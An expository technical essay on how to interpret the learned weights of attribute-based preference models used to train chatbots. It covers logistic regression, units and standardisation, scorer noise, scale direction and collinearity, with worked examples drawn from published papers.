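# Reading learned attribute weights as statements about what people value

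## How a preference model gets its weights, and the four claims a weight can make

A preference model is a statistical model that predicts which of two options a person will choose. Companies use these models to train chatbots. They show people two replies to the same prompt, record which reply each person picks, fit a preference model to the picks, and then train the chatbot towards replies that the model scores highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. The preference model is usually a large neural network that outputs one number per reply. The number may predict choices well, but it doesn't show why people chose one reply over another.

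An attribute-based preference model is easier to inspect. Its designers choose a list of named attributes, such as "gives enough detail" or "is factually correct". A person, a program or a language model gives each option a numerical score on every attribute, and a fitting procedure then uses people's recorded choices to find one weight per attribute. The weights fit in a short table, which researchers often report as a list of what people value. Whether the weights support that reading depends on how the model got them.

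### From choices to a formula

The raw data are pairwise choices. Each record shows a prompt, two options and which one the person picked, but not why. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) explains that two options usually differ in many ways at once, so a choice alone does not reveal which difference drove it. Its example is a student who picks Brown University over Penn State. Most people would guess that the small classes and liberal arts courses mattered and that Brown's earlier place in the alphabet did not, but nothing in a standard preference model rules out alphabetical order as the reason.

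The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, turns records of this kind into scores. It gives each option a positive strength, and the chance that one option beats another is its own strength divided by the sum of the two. An option of strength 3 therefore beats an option of strength 1 three times in four. If we take the logarithm of each strength and call it the option's score, the same rule becomes

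P(option 1 chosen) = sigmoid(score of option 1 − score of option 2),

where sigmoid(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)), a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1 and turns zero into exactly one half. Only the gap between the scores matters. Adding ten to both changes nothing.

An attribute-based preference model adds one assumption: an option's score is a weighted sum of its attribute scores. Subtracting one sum from the other leaves a weighted sum of attribute differences, and the formula becomes

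P(option 1 chosen) = sigmoid(w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + wₖdₖ).

Here d₁ is option 1's score on the first attribute minus option 2's, and w₁ is that attribute's weight. Their product is the attribute's contribution to this decision.

An attribute therefore contributes nothing when the two options tie on it, however large its weight. If the options tie on it in every pair of a dataset, the choices give no information about its weight. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "measurable preferences" for the features that do vary within pairs. In its example, if the two replies in every pair both express secular values or both express traditional ones, nobody can learn from the dataset which kind the annotators (the people who make the choices) prefer.

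The weights come from logistic regression, the standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome from numbers. The software starts with a set of weights, computes the probability the formula gives to each choice people made, and adjusts the weights until those choices are jointly as probable as possible. If there is no penalty on large weights, then for every attribute, the sum of its differences over the comparisons that option 1 won equals the sum over all comparisons of each difference multiplied by option 1's predicted chance of winning.

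People's choices enter the fit only through those totals. If two groups judge the same pairs of replies for quite different reasons but their totals agree, logistic regression will give both groups identical weights.

### The compositional preference model

Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Preference Models for Aligning LMs*, built an early model of this kind using a prompted language model as the scorer. They wanted a preference model that would overfit less than a neural network and that a human overseer could inspect.

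They wrote 13 attributes by hand: helpfulness, specificity, grasp of the user's intent, factuality, ease of understanding, relevance, readability, enough detail, bias, failure to consider individual preferences, repetitiveness, failure to consider context, and excessive length. For each attribute, they wrote a prompt that asks a language model to rate a reply from 1 to 10 and describes both ends of the scale. For "enough detail", 1 means "too little detail" and 10 means "very detailed". The prompt contains the conversation and a single reply, but not the rival reply or the person's choice. One version of the model used GPT-3.5 as the scorer, and another used Flan-T5-XL, a much smaller open model. A fourteenth input, the length of the reply, needs no language model.

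Go and colleagues then standardised each attribute's scores by subtracting the average over the training replies and dividing by the standard deviation, so a score of 1 means one standard deviation above average. They took the difference in scores between the two replies in each pair and fitted a logistic regression to 20,000 comparisons from each of two datasets. HH-RLHF holds conversations with an AI assistant, and SHP holds replies to Reddit posts. The regression included a penalty on large weights. They chose the penalty's form (L1 or L2) and strength by five-fold cross-validation, fitting on four fifths of the training data, testing on the remaining fifth, and rotating until each fifth had served as the test.

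In one test, the researchers drew 16 replies from a small language model, had a preference model pick the best, and asked another language model, Claude 2, to compare the pick with a random reply from the same batch. On HH-RLHF, the pick from the GPT-3.5 version of their model won 81% of the time in a single trial, compared with an average of about 59% for a conventional neural preference model. The win rate is evidence about the total score but not about each weight, because a total can predict well even when the individual weights are poor guides to anything.

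Others have since extended the design, mostly by replacing the hand-written list of attributes. Bravansky, Kubon and colleagues (2025), in *Dataset Featurization*, had a language model propose attributes and kept those that best helped another model reconstruct the texts. They report preference models that match or exceed those using the expert list of Go and colleagues. Movva and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that describes each pair of replies by about four active features out of 32, and had a language model put each feature into words. Wojtowicz and colleagues prompted a language model for reasons to pick either option, condensed the reasons into 10 or 15 named dimensions, and fitted separate weights for each participant. In all three methods, the last step is still a weighted sum inside a sigmoid.

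### Reading one weight

Go and colleagues print standardised scores for a few pairs of replies, and one pair is enough to show the arithmetic. A user asks what can be created with Java. One reply is a full sentence, saying that Java is a language for making applications that run on a computer. The other is the single word "Robots". The table takes the GPT-3.5 scores on four of the attributes and gives each attribute the same made-up weight of 0.25. (The size is realistic: the largest weight that the GPT-3.5 version received on HH-RLHF was just under that.)

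| Attribute | Score, full sentence | Score, "Robots" | Attribute difference | Contribution at weight 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 1.209 | 0.509 | 0.700 | 0.175 |
| Readability | 0.559 | 0.559 | 0 | 0 |
| Enough detail | 0.913 | −0.075 | 0.988 | 0.247 |
| Factuality | 1.690 | −0.569 | 2.259 | 0.565 |
| Sum | | | | 0.987 |

The sigmoid of 0.987 is about 0.73, so a model with only these four attributes would predict that 73% of people pick the full sentence. Readability contributes nothing because the two replies tie on it. Factuality and detail have equal weights, but factuality contributes more than twice as much because the replies differ more on it.

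The sum of 0.987 is a log-odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so an 80% chance is odds of 4. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, which is zero at a 50% chance. A weight is therefore how much the log-odds change when the attribute difference increases by one unit and the other terms in the formula stay fixed.

In the detail row, the two replies differ by almost exactly one standard deviation, so a weight of 0.25 adds about 0.25 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by e^0.25, or about 1.28. If the replies are otherwise level, the odds that the more detailed one wins rise from 1 to 1.28, and its probability of winning rises from 50% to about 56%. The same weight raises an 80% chance to 83.7%, and a 95% chance to only 96.1%. In close contests, the change in win rate is roughly the weight divided by four, but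 it is much smaller in lopsided ones.

So a weight has no single translation into a win rate. Movva and colleagues get round this by averaging. They report, for each feature, the average change in the predicted win rate when a reply has more of the feature than its rival, with length held constant. On LMArena, a site where users vote between two chatbots' replies, their figure for refusing the user's request is −31 points, and for Markdown formatting such as headings and lists it is +19. These numbers are easier to grasp than log-odds, though they belong to the pairs over which the averaging ran. (Their paper also states that a one-standard-deviation increase multiplies the *log-odds* by the exponential of the weight. It multiplies the odds. Multiplying the log-odds cannot be right, since at 50% they are zero and would stay zero.)

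The phrase "held fixed" also covers only the inputs in the regression. Go and colleagues estimate each weight alongside 13 others. Movva and colleagues run a separate regression for each feature, with the difference in length as the only other input, so their weight on Markdown formatting is not adjusted for anything else that well-formatted replies tend to have.

### Four claims

If a paper reports a weight of 0.25 per standard deviation on "enough detail", a reader could interpret the weight as any of four claims, each stronger than the one before.

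1. The weight describes the model's rule. This is true if the model computes its prediction with that number, and looking at the formula settles it.
2. The weight describes a pattern in the choices. This is true if, in new comparisons of the same kind, people pick the more detailed reply as often as the weight implies when the replies match on the other attributes in the model.
3. The weight describes a cause of the choices. This is true if adding detail to a reply, and changing nothing else, would shift people's choices towards it by about the amount that the weight implies.
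4. The weight describes a value that the people hold. This is true if detail is something that they want from a reply, and not merely something that sways them through habit or haste.

The first three claims have counterparts in statistics. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, separate the meanings of "this feature matters" by asking, for each, what it would be for the feature not to matter. In the functional sense, a feature is irrelevant if changing its value never changes the prediction function's output. Checking this requires no data about the world, so claim 1 is easy to check. In the conditional statistical sense, a feature is irrelevant if it carries no information about the outcome beyond what the other features carry. In the closely related predictive sense, it is irrelevant if leaving it out does not worsen the best achievable prediction. Both of these senses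 belong with claim 2. In the causal sense, a feature is irrelevant if intervening to change its value does not change the distribution of outcomes.

Raskutti and colleagues prove that these meanings coincide under certain conditions and give counterexamples where the conditions fail, for instance when features depend on one another or when the model has the wrong form. A later claim does not guarantee the earlier ones, either. For example, detail might strongly affect people's choices in general but show no pattern in a dataset where the two replies are always equally detailed. The evidence needed to make a claim increases from claim 1 to claim 4.

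The first two claims are easy to confuse. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) shows how far apart they can be, using a linear model that predicts five-year mortality for 25,535 people from age, income ratio, blood pressure and waist circumference. Body mass index was deliberately left out. The paper divides the credit for each prediction with two versions of Shapley values, a method from game theory. One version follows the model's own rule and credits each input with its weight times its distance from the average, so body mass index gets none. The other follows the correlations in the data and gives body mass index some credit, because it is correlated with inputs the model does use. Both answers are valid, the first as a description of the model and the second as a description of the people in the survey.

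Which claim a reader needs depends on the use. Chen and colleagues give the example of an applicant whom a bank's model has turned down for a loan. The applicant needs to know what that particular model responds to, so claim 1 is the useful one. Claim 1 is modest, but it is also the one a developer needs to predict what training a chatbot against a preference model will do. The training pushes the chatbot towards whatever the weights reward, even if the weights describe nobody's wishes.

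Claim 2 can fail even when the fitting has gone as intended, because people may not combine attributes by weighted sum. Under the formula, moving from 2 to 3 on a ten-point scale of detail counts for as much as moving from 8 to 9, and detail is worth the same in a wrong reply as in a right one. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (Kitch and Shah, 2026) examines what happens when a weighted sum is the wrong model, in a slightly different setting where evaluators rate an item on several criteria and also give it an overall score, as peer reviewers do with papers. Kitch and Shah prove that if the true relation between the ratings and the overall score is more complex than a linear one, and some combinations of ratings are much more common in the data than others, the coefficients can put two criteria in the wrong order of importance. On hotel ratings from Tripadvisor, a method that assumes only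 that a better criterion rating never lowers the overall score cut their proxy for the estimation error by up to 69% compared with linear regression, though the gain was modest relative to the noise in the ratings. A linear model may therefore predict nearly as well as a better model and still be less reliable about which criteria matter more.

### How the wording slides

Authors rarely say which claim they are making, and the verb often changes within a single paper. Go and colleagues write that a coefficient "indicates the importance of the feature" for predicting human preference judgements, which is claim 2. When they interpret their fitted compositional preference model (CPM), they use the coefficients to identify "the factors that most influence the CPM's decisions", which is claim 1. They close by suggesting that future work have language models discover the features "that determine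 these judgements". The goal is now claim 3, because the judgements are human and "determine" is a causal word.

Movva and colleagues are more explicit. They warn in a footnote that they "cannot be sure if these features causally affect human preference", but write in the main text on the same page that the features with the largest coefficients "have the largest effects on preference". Statisticians often use "effect" to mean only a coefficient, so a specialist may see no conflict between the two sentences, but a reader who skips the footnote will take the second as a causal claim.

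Papers usually move to claim 4 in a title or an introduction. Kitch and Shah say linear models are attractive because people can look at the weights and "infer the relative importance of each criterion", and they prove that this can mislead. But they also present their own, more flexible model as a way to "understand what evaluators care about". Their method protects against assuming the wrong formula, but it still learns from ratings alone. Even a perfect account of how ratings of soundness and contribution lead to an overall score would only describe a pattern in the ratings, which may not show what evaluators care about.

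## What the attribute scores do to a weight: units, noise and direction

The regression estimates the weights from the scorer's numbers, not from the replies. The same choices by the same people would produce different weights if the scorer used a different scale, reversed its direction or made more mistakes. A reader who knows the scale and its direction can correct for them with simple arithmetic. Scoring errors are harder to deal with because a table of weights doesn't show them.

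### Units and range

A weight is an amount per unit, and the unit varies between papers. If a model takes raw scores on a ten-point scale, its weights are changes in log-odds per point. If the developers standardise the scores first, as Go and colleagues did, the weights are changes in log-odds per standard deviation. Multiplying a weight per point by the standard deviation of the raw scores converts it into a weight per standard deviation. The conversion doesn't change any prediction, but it can change which attribute has the largest weight.

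Go and colleagues print enough example scores to convert some of their weights back to the original 1-to-10 scale. On helpfulness, every gap between two printed scores is a multiple of 0.35. GPT-3.5 had to answer with a number from 1 to 10, so if it answered in whole numbers, one point of helpfulness equals 0.35 standard deviations. The same method works for three other attributes. The last two columns are calculated from the printed figures.

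| Attribute | Weight per standard deviation | Standard deviations in one point | Weight per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.246 | 0.35 | 0.086 |
| Enough detail | 0.235 | 0.49 | 0.116 |
| Factuality | 0.187 | 0.28 | 0.053 |
| Readability | 0.184 | 0.32 | 0.059 |

When weights are measured per standard deviation, helpfulness has the largest, and factuality's is slightly larger than readability's. When they are measured per point, detail has the largest by a clear margin, and readability's is slightly larger than factuality's. GPT-3.5's factuality ratings had a standard deviation of about 3.5 points, compared with 2 for detail, and that wider spread accounts for much of factuality's weight in the published table.

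The effect is larger for an attribute that hardly varies. Suppose nearly all replies in a dataset are correct, so factuality has a standard deviation of only 0.3 points, and each point of factuality is worth 0.5 in log-odds. The standardised weight of factuality is then 0.15. Detail is worth 0.1 per point and has a standard deviation of 2 points, so its standardised weight is 0.20. The table would rank detail above factuality, although these people would need five extra points of detail to make up for one lost point of factuality.

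Decision analysts, who help people choose between options with competing objectives, have dealt with this problem for decades. Monat (2009) gives the example of a car purchase in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*. The buyer gives price a weight of 0.7 and gives fuel economy, performance and style 0.1 each. An Accord costs $16,100, a Saturn $16,000 and a Cavalier $15,900. A common procedure rescales each attribute so that the worst car on offer gets 0 and the best gets 10, which turns a $200 difference into the full ten points. The Cavalier then scores highest with 7.0, against 4.1 for the Saturn and 3.0 for the Accord (Monat prints 0.3, apparently a misplaced decimal point), even though it beats the other two only on price.

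The remedy is to adjust each weight in proportion to the attribute's range among the options. Monat's adjusted weight for price is 0.179, and the other three weights rise to between 0.2 and 0.31. With those weights, the Accord scores 8.2 and the other two options score 2.4 and 1.8 (arithmetic from Monat's figures). Readers therefore can't interpret an importance weight without knowing the range it applies to.

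People seem to find it hard to adjust their weights to the range of scores. Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, varied the ranges in an experiment and found that subjects changed their weights less than the theory requires. On an index where 1 is a full adjustment and 0 is none, Monat's survey of the literature puts their average at 0.34. Fischer (1995), in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, found that the amount of adjustment depends on how the researcher asks. People who rated importance directly hardly responded to the range (0.12 on the same index), while people who had to trade a specific change on one attribute against a change on another came much closer to full adjustment (0.63 to 0.78). So someone who says that accuracy matters most to them probably has no particular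 range in mind. A fitted standardised weight always depends on the spread of scores in the training data, so it can disagree with what the person says without either being mistaken.

Trade-offs avoid part of the difficulty. Keeney (2002), in *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs*, defines a value trade-off as how much a person must gain on one objective to compensate for a lesser achievement on another. In the table above, a gain of 1.35 points of helpfulness makes up for the loss of one point of detail. This exchange rate is the same whether the software worked in points or in standard deviations, provided that the reader converts the units, but it is still specific to the options people saw. Baron (2000), in *Measuring value tradeoffs*, points out that trade-offs inferred from people's overall ratings are useful only if they do not depend on irrelevant factors such as the range shown.

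The standardisation also affects how far a weight moves real decisions. Go and colleagues standardised scores over all replies, but the model uses the difference in scores between two replies to the same prompt, which are often similar. If the two scores have a correlation of 0.5, their difference has a standard deviation of 1. At a correlation of 0.9, the standard deviation is only 0.45, so a weight of 0.25 typically moves a decision by about 0.11 in log-odds.

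### Consistency and the overall size of the weights

Suppose two people judge the same pairs of replies, scored on the same scales. The first gets weights of 1.0 on detail and 0.5 on brevity, and the second gets 2.0 and 1.0. The second person may simply choose more consistently, rather than care twice as much about both attributes. Each of them would give up one unit of detail for two units of brevity, and when a pair of replies offers exactly this exchange, the model predicts that both people will pick either reply with 50% probability. The predictions differ when one reply has an advantage and no drawback. If it leads by one unit on detail and ties on brevity, the model predicts that the first person will pick it 73% of the time and the second 88%.

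The model cannot distinguish these explanations because it can estimate a person's weights only in combination with the amount of random error in their choices. A standard way to derive logistic regression is to suppose that a person's sense of how much better one reply is equals a weighted sum of the attribute differences plus a random error, which covers tiredness, misreading and everything the attributes leave out. Hess and Rose set out the algebra for models of travel choices in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?*, writing β for the underlying weights and α for a scale factor that rises as the random error shrinks. The choice probabilities depend only on α times β, so only that product can be estimated. Weights of (2.0, 1.0) could come from the first person's β with α doubled, or from a doubled β with the same α.

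In *The Role of the Scale Parameter in the Estimation and Comparison of Multinomial Logit Models*, Swait and Louviere (1993) warned marketing researchers that if two datasets have different amounts of random error, the fitted weights will differ in size even when the underlying preferences are identical. They proposed testing separately for equal weights and equal scale. To test for equal weights, researchers fit one set of weights to both datasets, with a single extra number that multiplies all the weights in one of them, and then check whether two separate sets of weights fit significantly better.

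If a company finds that specialists put a weight of 0.4 on factuality and crowd workers put 0.2, it should look at the other weights before concluding anything about factuality. If all the specialists' weights are twice as large, the specialists may only be making fewer careless picks. If only the factuality weight is twice as large, the two groups make different trade-offs. Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number doesn't change their signs, rankings or ratios, but ratios are only comparable across groups if the scores use the same units. If the company standardised each group's scores separately, the ratios can change for the reasons in the previous section.

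Researchers disagree about how far more elaborate models can separate scale from the weights. *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model* argues that much of the variation between consumers is a pure scale effect, in which all of a person's weights rise or fall together, and it models that effect alongside differences in individual weights. Hess and Rose reply that such models still estimate only the product of scale and weight. They say the models fit better because they allow more flexible distributions of weights across people, and that the better fit is no evidence that anyone has isolated consistency. They accept that linking scale to something measured, such as a characteristic of the respondent or the choice task, can help. Most published preference datasets for chatbots record little information of this kind, so it is safer to report the ratio of weights.

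### Noise in the scores

Inconsistent choices shrink all of a person's weights by the same factor, so the ratios between the weights stay the same. Noisy attribute scores also change the ratios, because they shrink each weight according to how badly the scorer measures that attribute.

The usual measure of noise in a set of scores is reliability, the share of their variation that comes from real differences rather than random scoring error. If an attribute's scores have a reliability of 0.5, a reported lead of one point corresponds on average to a true lead of half a point, so it moves people's choices half as much as a true one-point lead would. An attribute with a true weight of 0.8 per point therefore gets a fitted weight of about 0.4 if it is the only attribute in the model. This rule is exact for ordinary linear regression and close for logistic regression when weights are modest. Standardising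 the scores hides part of the loss because noise also widens their standard deviation. The weight per standard deviation is multiplied by the square root of the reliability, so it falls only from 0.8 to about 0.57.

The difference between two replies' scores is usually less reliable than the scores themselves, and the reliability of the difference is what matters here. Suppose a scorer has a respectable reliability of 0.8 and the two scores in a pair have a correlation of 0.6. Subtracting one score from the other cancels much of what the replies share but leaves the errors in. The standard formula gives the difference a reliability of (0.8 − 0.6) / (1 − 0.6), or 0.5.

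Running the scorer twice may not reveal errors in its scores. Go and colleagues set their language models to output the most likely answer every time, so a repeat run with the same prompt would give the same score. In a harder test, they had GPT-3.5 reword all the attribute descriptions. The replies picked by the Flan-T5 version then won 71.7% of comparisons against random replies, compared with 74.2% under the original wording, a difference within the margin of error. This is reassuring about the total score, but they do not report the weights from the reworded run.

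In their paper on *ENCORE*, a method for combining ratings on safety rules, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) make the most direct claim about noisy scores and small weights. With help from GPT-4, they picked ten rules from a pool of 100, such as respecting privacy or avoiding toxic language. Llama3-70B-Instruct, an open language model, rated the replies in about 70,000 pairs from 0 to 1 on each rule. For each rule, the researchers computed the entropy of the ratings, which is zero if every reply gets the same rating and highest if all possible ratings are equally common. They also computed the rule's accuracy, or how often the reply people preferred got the higher rating.

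Rules with higher entropy had lower accuracy. The correlation across the ten rules was −0.84 on HH-RLHF, −0.96 on PKU-SafeRLHF (another set of paired replies on safety) and −0.93 on the two combined. The pattern held in the extended version of *ENCORE* (2025) with a smaller scorer and with 20 rules.

Li and colleagues also prove a theorem stating that fitting drives high-entropy rules towards zero weight. At each step, the software adjusts a rule's weight by an amount that depends on the model's current error on each comparison times the rule's difference in ratings, summed over all comparisons. If the differences are unrelated to which reply won, the positive and negative terms cancel, the sum stays near zero, and a weight that started near zero stays there. Li and colleagues add that a partly noisy rule gets proportionally smaller adjustments.

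The argument is sound for rules whose ratings are uninformative, but the proof wrongly assumes that high-entropy ratings are uninformative. A scorer could use every rating equally often and still always rate the preferred reply higher. That rule would have maximum entropy and perfect accuracy, and the regression would give it a large weight. The correlations suggest that such rules are rare among the ones Li and colleagues tried, but this is an empirical finding about one family of scorers. They also do not report fitting weights to the human choices and finding that the high-entropy rules get weights near zero.

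ENCORE gives each rule a weight proportional to e^(−entropy/2), so the weights depend only on how the ratings are distributed, not on people's choices. On the safety tasks of RewardBench, a benchmark that tests whether a model ranks the better of two replies first, the resulting model scored 88.5%, against 85.5% for equal weights and 84.2% for random ones. ENCORE's weights measure how evenly Llama spread its ratings and don't rank people's safety concerns.

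The extended version notes that the rule that a reply "should condemn violence" has notably high entropy. Most replies have no occasion to condemn violence, and a scorer may well give a harmless recipe 0, 0.5 or 1 on that rule. If a fitted model then gave the rule a weight near zero, the likely reason would be poor ratings rather than indifference to violence.

A rule on which every reply gets the same rating has zero entropy, so the formula gives it the largest weight, although it cannot affect any decision. The extended version says a capable language model is unlikely to give constant ratings, and suggests that where they occur they may reflect a confident judgement that all the replies comply. That may be right, but replies that always tie on a rule cannot show how much people care about it.

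### Which way the scale runs

In Go and colleagues' model, Flan-T5's largest weight, 0.420, belongs to an attribute named "fail-to-consider-context". The scoring prompt has the language model judge whether the reply "fails to consider the original poster's context", but defines 1 as failing to consider it and 10 as taking it into account. The positive weight therefore means that replies that take the context into account tend to win, the opposite of what the name suggests.

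The same reversal applies to the attributes named "biased", "repetitive", "too-long" and "fail-to-consider-individual-preferences", where 10 is the best score. Go and colleagues explain this in an appendix, but the short table of top weights in the main text gives only the attribute names.

The wording of the prompts could also reverse the scores. If a prompt asks whether a reply "is too long" but assigns 10 to "not too long", a weak model may answer the question and ignore the scale. If it did so often, the sign of the weight would flip. The surest check is to look at scored examples, and a few are available for GPT-3.5. The full-sentence answer about Java scores 2.117 on considering context and the one-word answer "Robots" scores −0.239, which is the intended direction. Go and colleagues print no such examples for Flan-T5. Their reworded prompts remove the conflict for some attributes ("is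 repetitive" becomes "avoids unnecessary repetition") but not for the two "fails to consider" attributes.

### One dataset, two scorers

All of these effects can appear in a single comparison. Go and colleagues fitted their model to HH-RLHF twice, using the same 14 attributes and the same prompts, and changed only the language model that produced the scores. The table gives all the weights per standard deviation, with each attribute's rank in brackets and a description of its scale.

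| Attribute | A high score means | Weight, GPT-3.5 scores | Weight, Flan-T5 scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | very helpful | 0.246 (1) | 0.037 (9) |
| Enough detail | very detailed | 0.235 (2) | 0.244 (2) |
| Factuality | fully correct | 0.187 (3) | 0.227 (3) |
| Readability | very easy to read | 0.184 (4) | −0.120 (14) |
| Length | longer | 0.101 (5) | 0.075 (8) |
| Specificity | very specific | 0.094 (6) | 0.106 (6) |
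| Biased | not biased | 0.086 (7) | 0.178 (4) |
| Relevance | very relevant | 0.071 (8) | −0.056 (13) |
| Easy to understand | very easy | 0.069 (9) | 0.124 (5) |
| Fail to consider context | considers context | 0.043 (10) | 0.420 (1) |
| Too long | not too long | 0.016 (11) | 0.081 (7) |
| Repetitive | not repetitive | 0.014 (12) | 0.015 (11) |
| Intent | understands intent | −0.008 (13) | 0.024 (10) |
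| Fail to consider individual preferences | considers preferences | −0.056 (14) | −0.042 (12) |

Go and colleagues write that the orders of the coefficients "are generally consistent, except for a few features". The rank correlation between the two columns, calculated from their figures, is about 0.27, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. With only 14 attributes, the correlation would have to reach roughly 0.54 to be statistically significant by a conventional test. Without helpfulness, readability and context, the correlation among the other 11 rises to about 0.71, which gives some support to their description. But the exceptions include the top attribute in each column, whose weights readers are most likely to remember.

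The weights on detail and factuality agree in both size and rank. We can say with some confidence that, among these 14 attributes, replies that either scorer rates as more detailed or more correct win more often on HH-RLHF. Specificity ranks sixth in both columns, and repetitiveness gets almost no weight in either. The readability weights have opposite signs. One model predicts that, other things equal, people choose the more readable reply, and the other predicts that they avoid it. Each prediction correctly describes its own model (claim 1), but they can't both describe how people respond to readability itself.

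The two sets of scores give nearly the same total weight but divide it very differently among the attributes, so a difference in overall scale does not explain the disagreement. The weights add up to 1.28 with GPT-3.5's scores and 1.31 with Flan-T5's. Each sum is the change in log-odds for a reply that is one standard deviation higher on every attribute, so the models would predict that such a reply wins 78% and 79% of the time, respectively.

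The difference between the two columns could come from scorer error or from overlap between attributes. If Flan-T5-XL, the smaller of the two models, rates readability poorly, the weight on readability will be less reliable. Overlap is possible because Go and colleagues report that most of their attributes correlate positively. When two attributes carry much of the same information, small differences in scoring can shift weight from one to the other (statisticians measure the resulting loss of precision as variance inflation). The two columns alone aren't enough to separate these explanations, because changing the scorer changed both the errors and the overlap.

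Two results in the same paper suggest that overlap between attributes also affects the weights. The length scores are the same in both fits, yet the weight on length falls from 0.101 to 0.075 when the scorer for the other attributes changes, so the cause must be the other 13 columns of scores or a different penalty setting in the fit. Flan-T5's helpfulness scores receive a weight of only 0.037 in the full model, but when Go and colleagues used those scores alone to pick replies, the picks won 70.7% of comparisons against random ones, not far below the 74.2% for all 14 attributes together. Scores that were mostly noise could not have done that, so much of their information must also be present in the other attributes, which received most of the weight.

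## Attributes that move together: collinearity

A reply that answers a question well usually scores high on helpfulness, relevance and detail. This collinearity does little harm to a model's predictions, but it makes the individual weights less reliable, because the regression has to estimate each attribute's effect separately and people rarely choose between replies that differ in only one attribute.

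### Two attributes with correlation r

Suppose a model has two attributes, helpfulness and relevance, and the differences in each have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, with correlation r between them. The easiest case to start with is ordinary linear regression, where the formulas below are exact.

If researchers repeated their study with fresh comparisons of the same kind, each fitted weight would come out slightly different. The variance of a weight measures this scatter. Let one unit be the variance that each weight would have if the two attributes were uncorrelated. With correlation r, the standard formula gives

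variance of each weight = 1 / (1 − r²)

covariance of the two weights = −r / (1 − r²).

The covariance is negative when r is positive, so when the estimated weight on helpfulness is too high, the estimated weight on relevance tends to be too low. The variance of the sum of the weights is the two variances plus twice the covariance, or 2(1 − r) / (1 − r²), which simplifies to 2 / (1 + r) because 1 − r² = (1 − r)(1 + r). The variance of the difference is the two variances minus twice the covariance, or 2 / (1 − r).

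| Correlation r | Variance of each weight | Variance of the sum | Variance of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 2.78 | 1.11 | 10 |
| 0.95 | 10.3 | 1.03 | 40 |
| 0.99 | 50.3 | 1.01 | 200 |

The number in the second column is the variance inflation factor. At a correlation of 0.95 it is about 10, yet the sum of the two weights is more certain than it would be with uncorrelated attributes. The regression can estimate how much helpfulness and relevance matter together, but the data contain little information about how to split that total between them.

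We can see why by writing the model's score another way:

w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ = ½(w₁ + w₂)(d₁ + d₂) + ½(w₁ − w₂)(d₁ − d₂).

The regression estimates the sum of the weights from variation in d₁ + d₂, which has a variance of 3.9 when r is 0.95, and their difference from variation in d₁ − d₂, which has a variance of only 0.1. In most pairs, one reply scores higher on both attributes by a similar amount, so the choice shows only that people like the combination.

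The same formulas hold approximately for logistic regression. Comparisons that the model expects to be close carry more information than lopsided ones, so the correlation among the close comparisons matters most. If most comparisons are fairly close, one unit of variance is about 4 divided by the number of comparisons.

With 1,000 comparisons, uncorrelated attributes and true weights of 0.25 each, the standard error of a weight (the square root of its variance) would be about 0.06, small enough to be useful. At a correlation of 0.95, it would be about 0.20. The 95% interval for helpfulness would then run from about −0.15 to 0.65, while the interval for the sum of the two weights would run from 0.37 to 0.63. In about one such study in five, the estimated weight for either helpfulness or relevance would be negative, even though people in this example value both equally. Estimating each weight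 as precisely as with 1,000 comparisons and uncorrelated attributes would take about 10,000 comparisons.

With more attributes, the variance inflation factor for each one is 1 / (1 − R²), where R² is the share of its variation that the other attributes together can predict. An attribute can therefore have a high factor even if it isn't strongly correlated with any single other attribute.

### Sign flips that more data won't cure

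Collecting more comparisons reduces sampling error, but collinearity also magnifies small errors that do not average out. Let c₁ and c₂ be the weights that helpfulness and relevance would each get if they were the only attribute in the model. In linear regression, the weight on helpfulness when both are in the model is

w₁ = (c₁ − r·c₂) / (1 − r²),

and the formula for relevance is the same with c₁ and c₂ swapped. With true weights of 0.25 each and a correlation of 0.95, both attributes would get 0.4875 on their own. Now suppose a different scorer rates helpfulness slightly better and relevance slightly worse, so that the separate weights become 0.5075 and 0.4675 while the correlation stays the same. Each has moved by about 4%. The joint weights move from 0.25 and 0.25 to 0.65 and −0.15.

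This could happen with any number of comparisons, and it may partly explain why Go and colleagues got such different weights from their two scorers. With their 20,000 comparisons and attribute differences with a standard deviation near 1, the standard error of a weight would be below 0.05 even at a correlation of 0.95. Sampling error alone is therefore unlikely to explain the gap between the two weights on helpfulness.

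By the same formula, relevance gets a negative weight whenever its separate weight is less than r times the separate weight of helpfulness. At a correlation of 0.95, this can happen even to an attribute that predicts almost as well as its partner. The negative weight can correctly describe a pattern in the choices (claim 2). In that case, among replies with equal helpfulness scores, the one with the higher relevance score wins slightly less often. It would still be wrong to conclude that people dislike relevance.

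### Suppressors

In the extreme case, an attribute unrelated to people's choices still receives a substantial weight. Statisticians call such an attribute a suppressor variable. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) gives an example in which one input is the signal plus a disturbance, x₁ = s + d, and the other is the disturbance alone, x₂ = d. Subtracting x₂ from x₁ recovers the signal exactly, so the best weights are 1 and −1. A reader who takes the size of a weight as importance would conclude that the two inputs matter equally, although x₂ contains nothing about the signal.

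Attribute scores can easily have this structure. Suppose people choose replies only by how much useful detail they contain. The scorer tends to give smooth prose a higher rating for detail, so its detail ratings mix real detail with polish, while its readability ratings capture only the polish. The regression will put a positive weight on detail and a negative weight on readability, which removes the polish from the detail ratings. A reader of the published table would then be likely to conclude that people dislike readable replies, when readability has no influence on their choices.

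Flan-T5's weight of −0.120 on readability might have arisen from collinearity. To find out, we would need to know how well readability predicts choices on its own, which the table of coefficients doesn't show.

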